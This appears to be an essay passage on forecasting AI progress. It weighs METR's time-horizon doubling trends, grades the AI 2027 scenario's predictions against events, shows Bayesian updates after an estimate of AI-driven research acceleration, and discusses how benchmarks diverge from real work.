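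The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the size of the error. It is about 1,200 if the standard deviation is half a doubling, but only 1.6 if it is two doublings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, slightly more than one doubling. Much of that error would cancel out here because it would affect both readings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, far less than the difference between four months and seven. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

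A more serious problem is that the two readings came from different tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which described an earlier change to the task set, warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. If the new tasks made the November figure 1.8 times too high, the correct reading would be 15 hours and the evidence for the faster trend would disappear. But METR did need new tasks. In May 2026 it said that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and nearly every reading that would have favoured the faster trend was above that.

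The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold increases. The rise from 1 hour to 27 hours is entirely above 30 minutes, so the small differences in difficulty among shorter tasks can't explain it.

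Even being confident about which trend is right wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance if the faster trend is right and a 30% chance if the slower one is. When she considered the two trends equally likely, her forecast was 45%. The November reading raises it to 56%, and a reading of 7 hours would have lowered it to 33%. Both changes are modest, even though this is the most closely watched measurement in the field.

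The comparison also covers only two possibilities, but both trends could be wrong, or the right one could change. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was also 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then. If growth still has not slowed by the end of 2027, the prediction will have failed.

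### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many numbers, partly so that it could be checked later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method as writing a detailed story of the future, waiting, and comparing it with events. If events are roughly following the story, the group speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

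| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group's SWE-bench prediction was clearly wrong. The score was 72% when the group made the prediction, and it rose by only 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. The group also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than in the story, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. In August 2026, it named its forecast of public concern about AI as its biggest error. It wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey question, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It can choose a better question for its next forecast, but changing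 the question now would not make this forecast correct.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives a pace of 58–66%, the source of the group's figure of about 65%. Counting each prediction separately gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and most of those were on schedule. Part of the rise to 70–90% in August may have come from the group's removal of older predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. A modeller who wants to know whether progress has sped up should grade the same list each time.

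The grade for coding time horizons shows why she should also save the model's output on the day she publishes. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the group had shared, which contained an error. The grade therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

The group used its first grade to adjust the date. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo used a similar calculation in August to check his own forecast against the model. Agreement between the two provides limited support, because the same people wrote the story, graded it and chose the model's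 parameters, and they acknowledged the risk of unconscious bias. Having outsiders grade the story, and fixing the parameters before anyone runs the model, would reduce that risk.

### When the model met a surprise

Three months later, the model failed a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* story. In August, even the fastest-progress version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

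A sceptic who had bet all his money on that outcome at the August price would have ended up with more than 25 times as much, which is strong evidence against the model. The payout is open to dispute, though, because METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and the model gave the low end of that range a much higher probability. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

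Lifland and colleagues responded in part by keeping the model and its parameters and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. This is Bayes' rule applied inside the model. The median date became February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

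Filtering takes it for granted that one of the model's simulated futures is right, and a surprise this large should also reduce confidence in the model as a whole. Suppose someone trusted the model at 80%, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 20% chance of so large a speed-up. Using 4% for the model, her trust should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 44\%$$

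The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. It also compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. All of the forecasters now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

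News was the main cause of this revision, and it counted against the model. Readers could tell because the group had published its August distribution, so they could look up the probability of what happened next. The episode also shows how much a grade depends on one source. In August, AI's contribution to research was far behind the story's schedule, but less than three months later a new assessment put it ahead.

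### What a milestone can miss

Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best systems solve nearly all the tasks and the scores stop distinguishing between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve rapidly. If a forecaster's milestone is a one-year horizon, nobody may be able to tell whether AI has reached it, so she needs to choose a substitute measure beforehand.

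A measure can also keep rising without AGI coming closer. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and its researchers have found that AI does worse on messier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

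Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that estimates based on benchmarks give AI an 80% time horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as the one Google observes. A constant ratio of 33 would only delay the horizon for real work by about five doublings, or twenty months at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, which would mean that the horizon for real work is doubling more slowly than the benchmark trend.

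A forecaster can account for this doubt in her forecast. The forecaster who moved from 45% to 56% after METR's November reading assumed that the trend bears on AGI. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it has no bearing, her forecast should rise by only about half as much. She should then add a milestone that tests the connection, such as the horizon for real work inside AI companies also doubling every four months. If METR's horizon stays on the faster trend while the companies' figures lag further behind, she should give less weight to METR's next result.
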